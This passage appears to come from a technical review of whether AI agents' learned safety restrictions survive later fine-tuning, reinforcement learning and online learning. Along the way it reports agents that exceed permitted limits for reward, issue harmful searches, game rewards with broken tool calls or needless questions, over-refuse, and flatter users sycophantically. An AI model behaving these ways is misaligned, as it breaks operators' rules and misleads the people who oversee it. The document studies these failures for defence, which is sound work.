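The evidence is less clear on which property of the natural responses protects them. They averaged 117 words for Llama, against 36 for answers generated without the special preparation, and they varied more and fitted the prompt better. The researchers used *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under the original model, to predict how much safety a model would lose. Higher perplexity correlated with greater loss, at 0.49 to 0.67 within each model's experiments but only 0.28 when they pooled all the experiments.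 In a cleaner comparison, they chose different safe answers from the same pool of candidates for preference training. After further training, the model that had learned from the least probable safe answers gave harmful responses 65.8% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the one that had learned from the most probable. The difference supports the outlier account, but it is only about seven points, a small part of the total loss.

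The same experiments also test the token-depth idea, because Zhang and colleagues tried two variants that extend safety training beyond the opening words, one of them the method from the token-depth paper. With both variants, models usually lost less safety during further training, but often because they were already unsafe when it began. On Llama with stock refusals, the model trained with the deeper method gave harmful answers 77.4% of the time before further training and 82.0% after it, compared with 41.9% and 79.8% for ordinary safety training. Across the three models, neither variant lowered the final rate of harmful answers for stock refusals by more than four percentage points.

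These experiments also show that a good score before further training predicts little about how a model behaves afterward. One version of Mistral, which learned its restriction from standard preference pairs, gave harmful answers to 0.06% of the requests before it was trained further on harmless instructions and to 75.4% afterward.

### Agents trained on harmless tasks

Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned five models on demonstrations of harmless web navigation or coding tasks, then gave the resulting agents harmful tasks, such as sharing files illegally. For each model, they counted how many harmful tasks it refused in text and how many it carried out with its tools.

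| Model and type of task | Harmful tasks executed, before → after | Harmful tasks refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
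| GPT-4o mini, code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model executed more harmful tasks after the training, but this does not always mean it had become more willing. An agent can fail at a harmful task without refusing it, and the training made the agents more competent. Qwen neither executed nor refused about 83% of the harmful web tasks before fine-tuning, and 30% afterwards. It also refused more often after fine-tuning, so most of its increase in harmful executions seems to come from new skill. Llama gives clearer evidence that the training weakened the tendency to refuse, because its refusals on the web tasks fell by 24 percentage points while its harmful executions rose by 38. The web percentages are consistent with a test of only 63 tasks, in which case the rise in GLM's refusals would be a single task.

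When a chat model is fine-tuned into an agent, it also gains tools, which can reduce refusals on their own. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compared the same models with and without retrieval tools, and found that refusal rates fell when the models could search Wikipedia or the web. On tests of bias, agents built on two small models often refused less than versions whose weights had been altered to suppress refusal. The study suggests that instructions such as "search the web" lead the model to focus on carrying out a task rather than judging it. Comparing a chat model with a fine-tuned agent therefore mixes the effects of tools and training. Isolating the effect of training requires comparing the agent with the model before fine-tuning, using the same tools.

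### Search agents trained by reinforcement learning

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeSearch* that giving a model a search tool raised its rate of harmful outputs to as much as twice that of the model answering alone. When they also used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to factual questions, the rate rose to as much as three times the original. They ran this training on only two models. Outputs were more often harmful when the agent had searched, and more often still when its queries were unsafe.

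Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, found a less visible change. They trained Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model of 3 billion, rewarding a correct final answer and the proper format for reasoning and searching. A judge model then scored the models' responses to harmful requests from 0 to 100. The trained Qwen scored 92.5 for strength of refusal, compared with 91.8 for the original, and the trained Llama scored 97.1, compared with 96.2. A developer looking only at these scores would conclude that the restriction had survived.

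The researchers then added a short trigger that made the model search before it could refuse, such as an instruction to begin with "I need to search for more information". The trigger made the original models less safe, but it affected the trained ones much more. Their scores dropped by up to 23.8% for refusal and up to 69.6% for the safety of the search queries. When asked about money laundering, the original Qwen ran one harmless search and stopped, while the trained version ran three harmful ones, each about a different step of the process.

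When it had access to web search, the trained Llama issued harmful queries 57.1% of the time without needing a trigger, even though its refusal score was high. It had already sent the queries by the time it refused in its written answer. An agent's refusal rate can therefore remain constant while its probability of taking a forbidden action is high.

Yang and colleagues attribute the change to the reward, which favoured queries that closely repeat the question because these tend to find the answer. The original models often turned a harmful request into a safer query, such as one about the legal consequences. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose while the safety of searches under the trigger fell. The researchers also found a direction in the models' internal activity that affects how safe a query is, and training moved the models towards its harmful end. In Qwen, this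 direction was nearly unrelated to the one that controls refusal, which would explain how one could change without the other.

The trigger results also limit what the token-depth account can explain. When the researchers started the response with a refusal followed by a search call, the trained models still searched for harmful material, so restricting the opening words did not restrict the tool call that followed.

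The two search studies had different results when no trigger was used. Zhan and colleagues found more harmful outputs after reinforcement learning, while Yang and colleagues found the scores almost unchanged. The studies used different requests, prompts and judges, and a response can contain harmful details even if a judge rates it as a refusal, so neither result shows that the other is wrong.

### A restriction that mostly survived

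The ticket agent's rule, to ask before deleting, differs from all of these restrictions because the request itself is legitimate. Plaut (2026) studied restrictions of this kind in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, using ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's metformin dose without giving the new dose. A safe agent asks for it. Before Plaut's further training, Qwen 2.5 7B made up a dose and overwrote an existing medication order, even though its developer had already given it safety training.

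Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. All of them acted too readily at the start, so there was little safe behaviour to lose. He therefore trained them for safety first, using DPO, which learns from pairs of responses. The pairs came from 3,888 task attempts by 27 models. Two evaluator models scored the attempts from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut then trained each model again with DPO, this time on helpfulness alone. He trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half, always scoring the test results with the evaluator that had not scored the training data.

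To measure what survived, he compared three versions of each model: one trained on safety only (S), one on helpfulness only (H), and one on safety and then helpfulness (S,H). *Persistence* is the share of the safety difference between the first two that remains in the third:

persistence = (safety of S,H − safety of H) / (safety of S − safety of H)

With invented scores of 2.5 for S, 1.5 for H and 2.3 for S,H, persistence would be 0.8. A value of 1 means the helpfulness training removed none of the gain from Plaut's safety training, and 0 means it removed all of it. The same calculation with the roles reversed gives the persistence of helpfulness through later safety training. The table shows Plaut's results for two strengths of the DPO penalty that keeps a model near its reference model.

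| Model | Safety kept, weaker penalty | Safety kept, stronger penalty | Helpfulness kept, weaker penalty | Helpfulness kept, stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Phi 4 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 1.05 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

On average, 84% of the safety gain survived further training, while later safety training removed almost all of a helpfulness gain. Across all the training sequences, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, and a straight line accounted for most of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both at once did not avoid this trade-off, since the result fell on the same line. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored well on both measures, with 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness according to one evaluator, so the trade-off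 isn't inherent in the tasks.

### Why this result differs

One difference is what counts as safe. In the earlier studies, a safe model declines to help instead of completing the task. In most ToolEmu tasks, a safe model first gathers information or asks a question, which can be part of doing the task well. Plaut suggests this overlap between safety and helpfulness may explain the result, since a model trained for safety might already be close to a good solution for helpfulness.

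The way Plaut selected the pairs may also have made the second round of training less likely to weaken the restriction. A pair entered the helpfulness data only if the scores of its two responses differed by at least 2 points. In his table of typical scores, an agent that asks and offers clear options gets 2 for helpfulness, and one that completes the task unsafely gets 3. These scores differ by only 1 point, so the data would contain few pairs that taught the agent to prefer unsafe completion over asking. A total refusal scores 0, so many pairs would instead teach the agent to prefer asking over refusing. This is an inference from the study's design, and Plaut did not test it.

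DPO also learns from a fixed set of attempts, most of them by other models. In reinforcement learning, a model that finds a forbidden shortcut can become more likely to try similar ones in later attempts, but DPO on a fixed set has no such feedback loop. The 84% is therefore weak evidence of how a restriction would hold up under reinforcement learning, even for the same models and tasks.

The penalty is a third possible explanation. In the second round, it held the model close to its safe behaviour because the reference was the safety-trained model. Plaut argues that this can't explain the persistence, because the same penalty tied the model to the unsafe original in the first round and the model still moved a long way. This is a good argument against the penalty as the whole explanation, since a smaller movement under an equal penalty suggests that the training pushed the model less. But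 the penalty could still have preserved safe behaviour that even a weaker push would otherwise have removed, and there was no second round without a penalty to compare with.

Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. He used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, though increasing the number of added weights made little difference. The experiment shows that a restriction on an agent can survive later training, but it covered only one benchmark and four fairly small models, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

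### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning can train a model on responses that are very improbable under its current weights. In *on-policy* reinforcement learning, the model trains on responses it has just produced, so the update mostly changes how often it gives answers it already gives. This is a reason to expect reinforcement learning to disturb other behaviour less. Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) reported in *RL's Razor* that it causes less forgetting of earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning.

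In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) applied this comparison to refusals. They studied *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which an automatic check, such as a comparison with the correct answer to a mathematics problem, determines the reward. They tested models on five sets of harmful requests before and after training. After reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 0.02 lower, and the share of harmful answers was 3 percentage points lower. After supervised fine-tuning, the score was 0.83 higher and the share was 25 percentage points higher.

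The averages make reinforcement learning look somewhat safer than it was. Several models in the reinforcement learning group started from base versions without the safety training that chat models receive. One of these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, initially gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the requests in the largest set (1,000 requests), and to 38.0% after one of the training runs. Such a model has hardly any restriction to lose, and its improvement lowers the group's average rate of harmful answers. The table shows results on this set only for models that started from a version trained to follow instructions safely.

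| Model after further training | Method and task | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeR1-7B | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Cho and colleagues' 7B model | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Cho and colleagues' 32B model | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| OpenThinker-32B | Supervised, mathematics | 9.9% | 27.5% |
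| s1.1-32B | Supervised, mathematics | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Reinforcement learning still does much better than supervised fine-tuning. But the rise for the 32B model is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, although that model changed little on the other four sets. The two supervised models were existing public ones, trained on different data from the reinforcement learning runs, so the data may explain part of the gap between the methods. A fair test would train models with both methods on the same problems and stop when they reached the same accuracy.

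Cho and colleagues also prove a result about when safety should stay constant. They start from the formula already given for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength b, with the success rate of each way of answering as its reward. Compared with the starting policy, the average safety of the answers changes by

covariance(safety, exp(success/b)) / average of exp(success/b)

with both terms computed under the starting policy. If successful answers are no more and no less safe than unsuccessful ones, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. For mathematics problems this is plausible. For the ticket agent it is false, because deletion is both unsafe and successful. With a deletion probability of 1 in a million, a reward advantage of 1 and b = 0.1, the formula gives a 2.2-point loss of safety, the same result as the two-action model.

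The proof has another gap, which also affects mathematics training. It describes the best policy on the training prompts, but the tests used harmful requests that were not among them. Whether training changes refusals on those requests depends on the weights the tasks share, which the proof leaves out. The KL penalty probably did not protect the refusals in the experiments either. Its strength was 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model, far too weak to hold back a response that earned more reward. The refusals more likely survived because harmful answers earned no reward.

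These results fit better with those for search agents than they first appear to. In both cases, reinforcement learning on harmless tasks left ordinary refusals largely in place. Yang and colleagues found the damage only when they forced a search, while Cho and colleagues gave their models no tools and used no such trigger. Search training also teaches models to repeat the question as a query, which is dangerous when the question is harmful, whereas learning to solve equations teaches no comparable habit.

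Reinforcement learning may also do less damage than supervised training when the aim is to install a restriction. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained a reasoning model on the same safety data with each method. Both made the model safer. Its score on a mathematics competition stayed about the same after supervised training and rose slightly after reinforcement learning. On a harder science test, supervised safety training lowered the model's score. The experiment measures how much reasoning ability survives safety training, but it does not show whether the new restriction would survive later training on tasks.

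### Whether the training favoured violations

The experiments differ in which route of erosion, the direct or the indirect, they could have detected.

| Experiment | Further training | Did the training favour the forbidden behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Qi, Zeng and colleagues, attack | Ten harmful examples | Yes, by imitation |
| Zhang and colleagues | General instructions or mathematics | No |
| Hahm and colleagues | Demonstrations of harmless tasks | No, but the demonstrations taught the agent to carry out tasks |
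| Zhan and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on factual questions | No, but it rewarded a habit that is unsafe for harmful requests |
| Cho and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code | No |
| Plaut | Preference pairs for helpfulness | Perhaps slightly, depending on the pairs |

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) comes closest to separating the two routes for an agent. The study fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B on different sets of synthetic tool-use records, including an adversarial set and a version of it filtered to leave only benign behaviour. It then tested the models in scenarios where they could leak information or resort to blackmail. Leaking rose well above the original model's rate, and was most frequent after training on the adversarial set or its filtered version. Blackmail stayed below 3% for every model. The leaking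 results suggest that a training set may still be unsafe even if it contains no violations. However, the study used supervised training on records that only resemble those from reinforcement learning, so no reward was involved.

None of these experiments uses reinforcement learning to train a restricted agent on tasks where breaking the rule earns a higher reward, as it does for the ticket agent. Rad and colleagues rewarded the wrong behaviour by corrupting a programming model's tests, but that model had no restriction to lose. The measured losses therefore mostly reflect the indirect route, and the speed of the direct route has been calculated but not measured. An experiment could measure it by training an agent to ask before deleting, then training two copies on the same tickets. A simulated approver would answer the first copy at once, so asking and deleting would earn the same reward.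 Nobody would answer the second copy, so it could close tickets only by deleting. Any extra deletions by the second copy would be due to the reward.

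## Keeping and testing a learned restriction through retraining and online learning

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) rewarded violations directly, although its rules came from written instructions instead of earlier training. An agent could finish the paper's simulated workplace tasks within the rules, but breaking the rules earned more reward than any permitted strategy. In one task, the instructions limited how much the agent could use an external service to complete computing jobs, but the software let it exceed the limit. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, using GRPO and a reward that depended only on the task. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, after 128 updates the model broke the rules and gained reward by doing so in 97.9% of attempts at tasks of that kind.

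The model already broke some of these rules before training, so the experiment does not measure how long a strong learned restriction would last. It does show that training can weaken a restriction quickly once violations are common enough for the reward to reinforce them. To counter this, a developer can change the reward, add safety tasks, limit how far the weights move, or repeat the safety training afterwards.

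### Changing the reward

Shen's remedy was to subtract 1 from the score of any attempt that broke a rule at any point. Under the break-even rule for a grader that catches every violation, this penalty has to exceed the gap between the best score with a violation and the best score without one. Shen then tested the agents on 32 new tasks in which the evidence they needed changed during the work. Agents trained with the penalty finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for agents trained on task reward alone. Both groups completed all the work, so the penalty did not measurably reduce task completion there. When Shen introduced the penalty only after an agent had learned to break the rules, it removed only some of the violations, which is a reason to include it from the first run.

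The method needs a reliable record of violations. For the ticket agent this is easy, because a program can compare the database's log of deletions with the list of approvals.

A simpler option is to give no credit for a ticket closed by an unauthorised deletion. The deletion then scores 0, the same as leaving the ticket open, and D, its reward advantage, falls from 1 to 0. This removes the direct pressure to delete but does not discourage deletion. If the test copy also has a simulated approver who answers half the requests in time, asking scores 0.5 on average, D becomes −0.5, and training favours asking.

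Attempts that violate the restriction need to stay in the training data with their low score. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts never received a negative reward. The team fixed this by including the broken calls as negative examples. A developer who discarded every attempt with an unauthorised deletion would create the same problem, since the agent could avoid a negative reward on a hard ticket by deleting a record.

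In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalise individual actions. A program checks each command against fixed rules and applies the penalty only to the tokens of the offending command, while the task reward still applies to the whole attempt. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent solves with shell commands, the program flagged destructive commands such as dropping a database. Over five training runs of a model with four billion weights, violations fell from 3.71 per attempt with task reward alone to 0.66 with the penalty. The agent issued about 13 productive commands per attempt instead of 4, so the penalty did not make it passive. It solved 9.7% of the tasks with the penalty, compared with 12.2% without it, a difference within the variation between runs.

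When a model fails nine tasks in ten, it is hard to tell how much the penalty reduces task success. A rate of 0.66 violations per attempt would be far too high for a production database. On simpler simulated tasks in system administration and customer service, nearly all attempts had no violations and success remained high.

When Li and Shi trained with the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing avoids every penalty. Their full method also gives credit for the required step, such as checking a precondition, and starts from a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour. Without the credit and the examples, results varied from run to run. They phase out the penalties and credits once the agent complies consistently. This phase-out makes sense for their rules, which they define as rules that don't affect whether the task succeeds. For the ticket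 agent, phasing out the penalty would bring back the pressure to delete.

Some rules are too vague for a program to check, so the developer needs a judge model. *RUBAS* (2026) describes a reward that scores the whole attempt on helpfulness and on the safety of the tool calls, their arguments and the written response. It reports that this made several models safer without making them less useful. Scoring the arguments separately is useful for a rule like the ticket agent's, which allows a command on one record and forbids it on another. But a judge makes mistakes, and a penalty based on its verdicts must be larger to compensate.

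### Adding safety tasks to the run

Safety tasks put the agent in situations where the restriction matters, so some updates strengthen the restriction while others train the agent for the task reward. These tasks can also counteract indirect erosion of the restriction.

The mix of harmful and harmless requests in training affects how readily a model refuses. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning on 2,000 requests and varied the harmful share from 10% to 90%. They used separate rewards for safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. As the harmful share rose, the model resisted more attacks but also refused more harmless requests. In early runs with only harmful requests, it learned to refuse everything, and its responses became very short. Adding harmless requests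 that look harmful reduced unnecessary refusals without making the model less safe. The ticket agent's training would similarly need cases where it should act without asking, such as correcting a phone number.

*DataRx* (2026) reports that mixing randomly chosen safety examples into fine-tuning for a specific task gave inconsistent results, and proposes a way to select them. *LSSF* (2026) notes that safety examples help little when the training set also contains harmful ones. A company adapting someone else's model may not have the original safety data. *GR-SAP* (2026) addresses this by sampling requests, recording the model's own responses before fine-tuning, and mixing these pairs into the new data.

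A reward given only on one kind of request can also change a model's behaviour on other kinds. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, wanted a model to consider harmful readings of a request in its private reasoning and still give a safe answer. They rewarded harmful reasoning only on harmful requests. In the first version, the reasoning also became more harmful on ordinary requests, and the answers to those requests became less helpful. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent this. Training became stable after they rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately.

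### The Beam model

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using safety tasks in a much larger model, with 501 billion weights. Reflection, an AI company that publishes its models' weights, first trained two models. One specialised in coding, search and other agent tasks. The other, the *alignment teacher*, specialised in conversation, following instructions and safety.

Safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5% in the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning. They included single requests, longer conversations, attempts to trick the model and dangerous tool calls, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. A judge model passed a response if it answered a harmless request, or if it refused or redirected a harmful one. Reflection left out the tasks that the model already handled reliably after supervised fine-tuning. This concentrates the training on unsolved cases,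 but the model gets no practice on the solved ones during the run.

Compared with the supervised model, reinforcement learning raised refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. In the next stage, refusal fell by 4.4% and compliance rose by 9.9%. These are relative changes, not percentage points. The released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. The earlier rates in the table are calculated backwards from those figures, assuming that they come from the same test and that Reflection measured each change from the stage before.

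| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | about 86% | about 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | about 93% | about 74% |
| Released model, after the next stage | 88.9% | 81.5% |

By this estimate, reinforcement learning cut the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 14% to 7%, and the next stage raised it to 11%. The share of harmless requests that the model refused rose from 17% to 26% and then fell to 18.5%. These figures reflect everything in the training mixture, so they don't isolate the effect of the 5%.

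The next stage was *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, which trains a new model, the student, to imitate both specialists. Reflection built the student from a checkpoint that preceded both specialists and fine-tuned it on their combined supervised data and on examples they had generated. The student then attempted tasks itself. For each attempt, one of the specialists acted as the teacher and supplied its probabilities for every possible next token, and training reduced the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. This stage used no task reward or safety reward.

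The student never had the alignment teacher's weights and copied its refusals imperfectly, so the 4.4% fall is not a case of task reward eroding a restriction in one set of weights. Both measures moved back towards the supervised model, which is where an incomplete copy would probably end up, because the student had started from similar supervised data.

The choice of teacher also matters for an agent. All the safety tasks went to the alignment teacher, and all the coding, terminal and search tasks went to the other teacher. If only the alignment teacher had a habit such as asking before deleting something, that habit would reach the student's terminal work only through shared weights or the tool-use cases among the safety tasks. Reflection looked for such a split by placing hard reasoning problems inside conversational requests. The student still reasoned well, but models sometimes needed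 stronger cues before they showed the alignment teacher's behaviour. A developer who merges models this way should test each restriction on the kind of task where it applies.

Some of the alignment teacher's tool-use tasks required follow-up questions to a simulated user, and after training on them Reflection's model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection reduced this by adding penalties. Composer developed a similar habit under a different reward. Jackson and colleagues found that it had started asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits dropped until they changed the reward. Penalising the ticket agent for unnecessary questions could also discourage it from asking for approval, so the developer should exempt required questions from the penalty and test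 the approval rule again afterwards.

### Limiting how far the weights move

A developer can extend the KL penalty beyond the training tasks by also comparing the policy with a fixed restricted checkpoint on tickets that tempt the agent to delete. Another approach, the *proximal term*, penalizes changes in the weights themselves. It covers situations that neither set of tickets includes, but it also penalizes wanted changes. According to *LSSF*, the proximal term in an earlier method called Lisa somewhat limited performance on the new task.

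Lowering the learning rate is simpler. *DataRx* found that models lost more safety with higher learning rates, and when their safety was weaker to begin with. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) compared two constraints while fine-tuning a three-billion-weight model on harmful examples, a harsher test than ordinary retraining. One constraint failed badly at higher learning rates, while the other, which adapts during training, kept the attack success rate low throughout. In the two-action model, halving the learning rate only doubles the number of updates before deletion becomes common. The agent also learns the rest of its job half as fast, so the benefit disappears if the developer trains for twice as long to compensate.

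### Repeating the safety training

A developer can also let the restriction weaken and repair it before release. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tried this on a seven-billion-weight model that had trained itself on coding tasks. A short round of safety training raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before the self-training. They tried this on only one model, and more safety training might have done better.

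Retraining a model to restore a restriction can also undo the gains from task training, as later safety training did in Plaut's experiments. A developer who alternates the two should therefore measure task performance after restoring the restriction. The next round of task training can weaken the restriction again, so the developer has to repeat the repair after every round.

### Testing each new checkpoint

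None of these methods guarantees that the restriction will survive further training, so the developer must test every checkpoint it may release. If the agent violates the rule with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no violations in n trials is (1 − p)^n. When no violations are seen, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large n, this is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

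With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 violations in a million decisions. The developer would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to 1 in a million. A single violation among the 3,000 trials would raise it to about 0.16%.

A test of this size would also usually miss the early erosion of a restriction. If the agent's violation rate rose tenfold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, 97% of such tests would still find no violations. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only 5% would find none. How much warning the test gives depends on the update rule. In the two-action model, the violation rate takes about ten weekly runs of 1,000 updates to rise from 1 in 1,000 to one half under the plain policy gradient, but it can rise that far within a single run under the natural gradient. A developer should therefore test checkpoints during the run as well as at the end.

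The trials also have to be independent and representative. A test that runs 30 tickets 100 times each has 3,000 trials but covers only 30 situations. Even if the agent deletes no records in any trial, it might still delete them in up to about 10% of situations. If deletion is tempting in one ticket out of 100, 3,000 random tickets include only about 30 of these. Testing 3,000 tickets where deletion is tempting is more efficient, because it gives a much tighter bound on how often the agent deletes records in those cases.

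In Shen's experiment, task training produced violations on nine tasks where the original model had shown none in 36 attempts. But zero violations in 36 attempts is consistent with a rate as high as about 8%, so the original model could already have had the tendency without the test catching it.

Short tests miss some violations. An agent that violates a rule in 0.1% of its decisions has an 18% chance of at least one violation in a task with 200 decisions. Long tasks also create situations that short ones lack. Shen gives the example of a user who withdraws permission to use an external service and later restores it for public data only. If the agent then resumes its old workflow, it might send restricted data. In other tasks, editing a document cancels an earlier approval, or calls spread across several accounts exceed a shared limit. The ticket agent might get approval to delete one record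 early in a session and use that approval to delete another record an hour later.

The test also has to count attempts that an external restriction blocks. If the test copy uses the restricted database login, no deletion can be executed, so a test that counts only executed deletions would give a perfect score even to an agent whose learned restriction had completely eroded. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a method for evaluating agents that use tools, counts a forbidden side effect whether the agent proposes it or executes it. *LCO* (2026) likewise instructs a judge to consider attempts that failed or were blocked. *AgentBoundary* also reports task success, unsafe behaviour and over-refusal separately, so a high success rate can't offset unsafe behaviour.

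### Systems that learn from their users

Online learning makes this testing harder. Composer's fastest pace is one checkpoint every five hours, so running 3,000 trials on each would mean about 14,400 trials a day. The results for one checkpoint also provide no firm bound for the next, because its weights are different.

Online learning also changes the training data. The developer chooses the tickets for weekly retraining, but in online learning each checkpoint's behaviour determines what the next one learns from. If one checkpoint deletes duplicates slightly more often, the next batch contains more deletions, and feedback from satisfied customers reinforces them. The harm may not be noticed until months later, when somebody looks for the missing invoices, and by then the agent has gone through hundreds of updates.

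Published results from deployed systems concern performance. Jackson and colleagues report that a version of Composer 1.5 trained on user interactions had 2.28% more of its edits remain in users' code and received 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor uses the same approach for Tab, its earlier edit-suggestion system. A new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Online learning can evidently teach a model to hold back from actions users dislike, but none of these figures measures whether a restriction survived.

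Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model has more ways to exploit its reward when it learns from a live product. But they argue that real users make such exploits easier to find, because people trying to get work done notice when the model cheats, so each exploit works like a bug report. This is plausible for a broken tool call, which frustrates the user, but less convincing for an action that pleases the user and harms someone else. For example, the ticket agent might delete a record that the customer wants gone but the company needs.

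Training on user approval can work against a learned limit. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

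OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. OpenAI updated GPT-4o occasionally rather than continuously, so this was not strictly online learning. The same kind of feedback would have the same influence in a system that updates every few hours, but people would have less time to notice.

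### Changes to weights and changes to memory

Shao and colleagues studied *self-evolving* agents, which improve themselves without user feedback. Their experiments separate agents that update their weights from agents that only accumulate memory.

Absolute-Zero updates a model's weights by having it invent coding tasks and learn by solving them. Every model tested became less safe after this training. In a run of 200 training steps with a safety test every ten steps, safety declined gradually, even though the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. This fits the indirect route. Several of these models started from base versions without a chat model's usual safety training, so they had less of a restriction to lose. A separate agent that learned to operate a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing websites.

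Memory greatly reduced refusals even though the weights stayed the same. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote down the strategies it had learned. It refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before this, and 54.4% with the notes in its context. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

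The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that stored past cases and their ratings. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to their logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before this and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings. The timing is uncertain because each measurement used only ten test questions, and even ten safe answers would leave an upper bound of about 26% on the rate of unsafe answers. Still, one stored case can influence every later decision that retrieves it, whereas one example in a large training batch normally changes the weights very little.

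A developer can fully reverse the effect of accumulated memory by deleting the notes or restoring an earlier copy. But testing the model with an empty memory does not measure how the deployed agent will behave. If the ticket agent keeps notes on past tickets, the developer needs to test it with those notes and test again as they grow.

### Release gates, frozen comparison models and rollback

A *release gate* is a set of tests that a checkpoint must pass before it reaches users, like the ones Cursor runs on each new version of Composer. The GPT-4o case shows that a gate can catch only the problems its tests cover. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and committing to block releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good and the evidence against a release is only qualitative.

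For the ticket agent, the gate should include a fixed limit on proposed deletions that improvements elsewhere can't offset. The developer should also count how many checkpoints fail the test. A model that violates the rule in 0.1% of trials has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-trial test with no violations. If the developer keeps retraining and testing until a checkpoint passes, and the true violation rate stays the same, there is a more than 50% chance that at least one checkpoint will pass within 14 tries.

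Comparing each checkpoint only with its predecessor lets small losses accumulate. Suppose every release raises the rate of violations by 5%, too little for the gate to detect. With a release every five hours, the rate doubles in about three days and rises more than a thousandfold in a month. To measure the total change since the start, the developer can keep a *frozen comparison model*, an unchanged copy of the original restricted checkpoint, and run it on the same tests as each new checkpoint. This also helps when the tests change. If both models do worse on this month's tickets, the tickets have become harder, and if only the new one does worse, the restriction has weakened.

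*Rollback* means returning to an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI completed the GPT-4o update on a Friday, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the damage, and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. In those four days, a system that releases a checkpoint every five hours could have released 19 more. An online system therefore needs to stop releasing updates as soon as monitoring finds a problem, before anyone has identified the cause.

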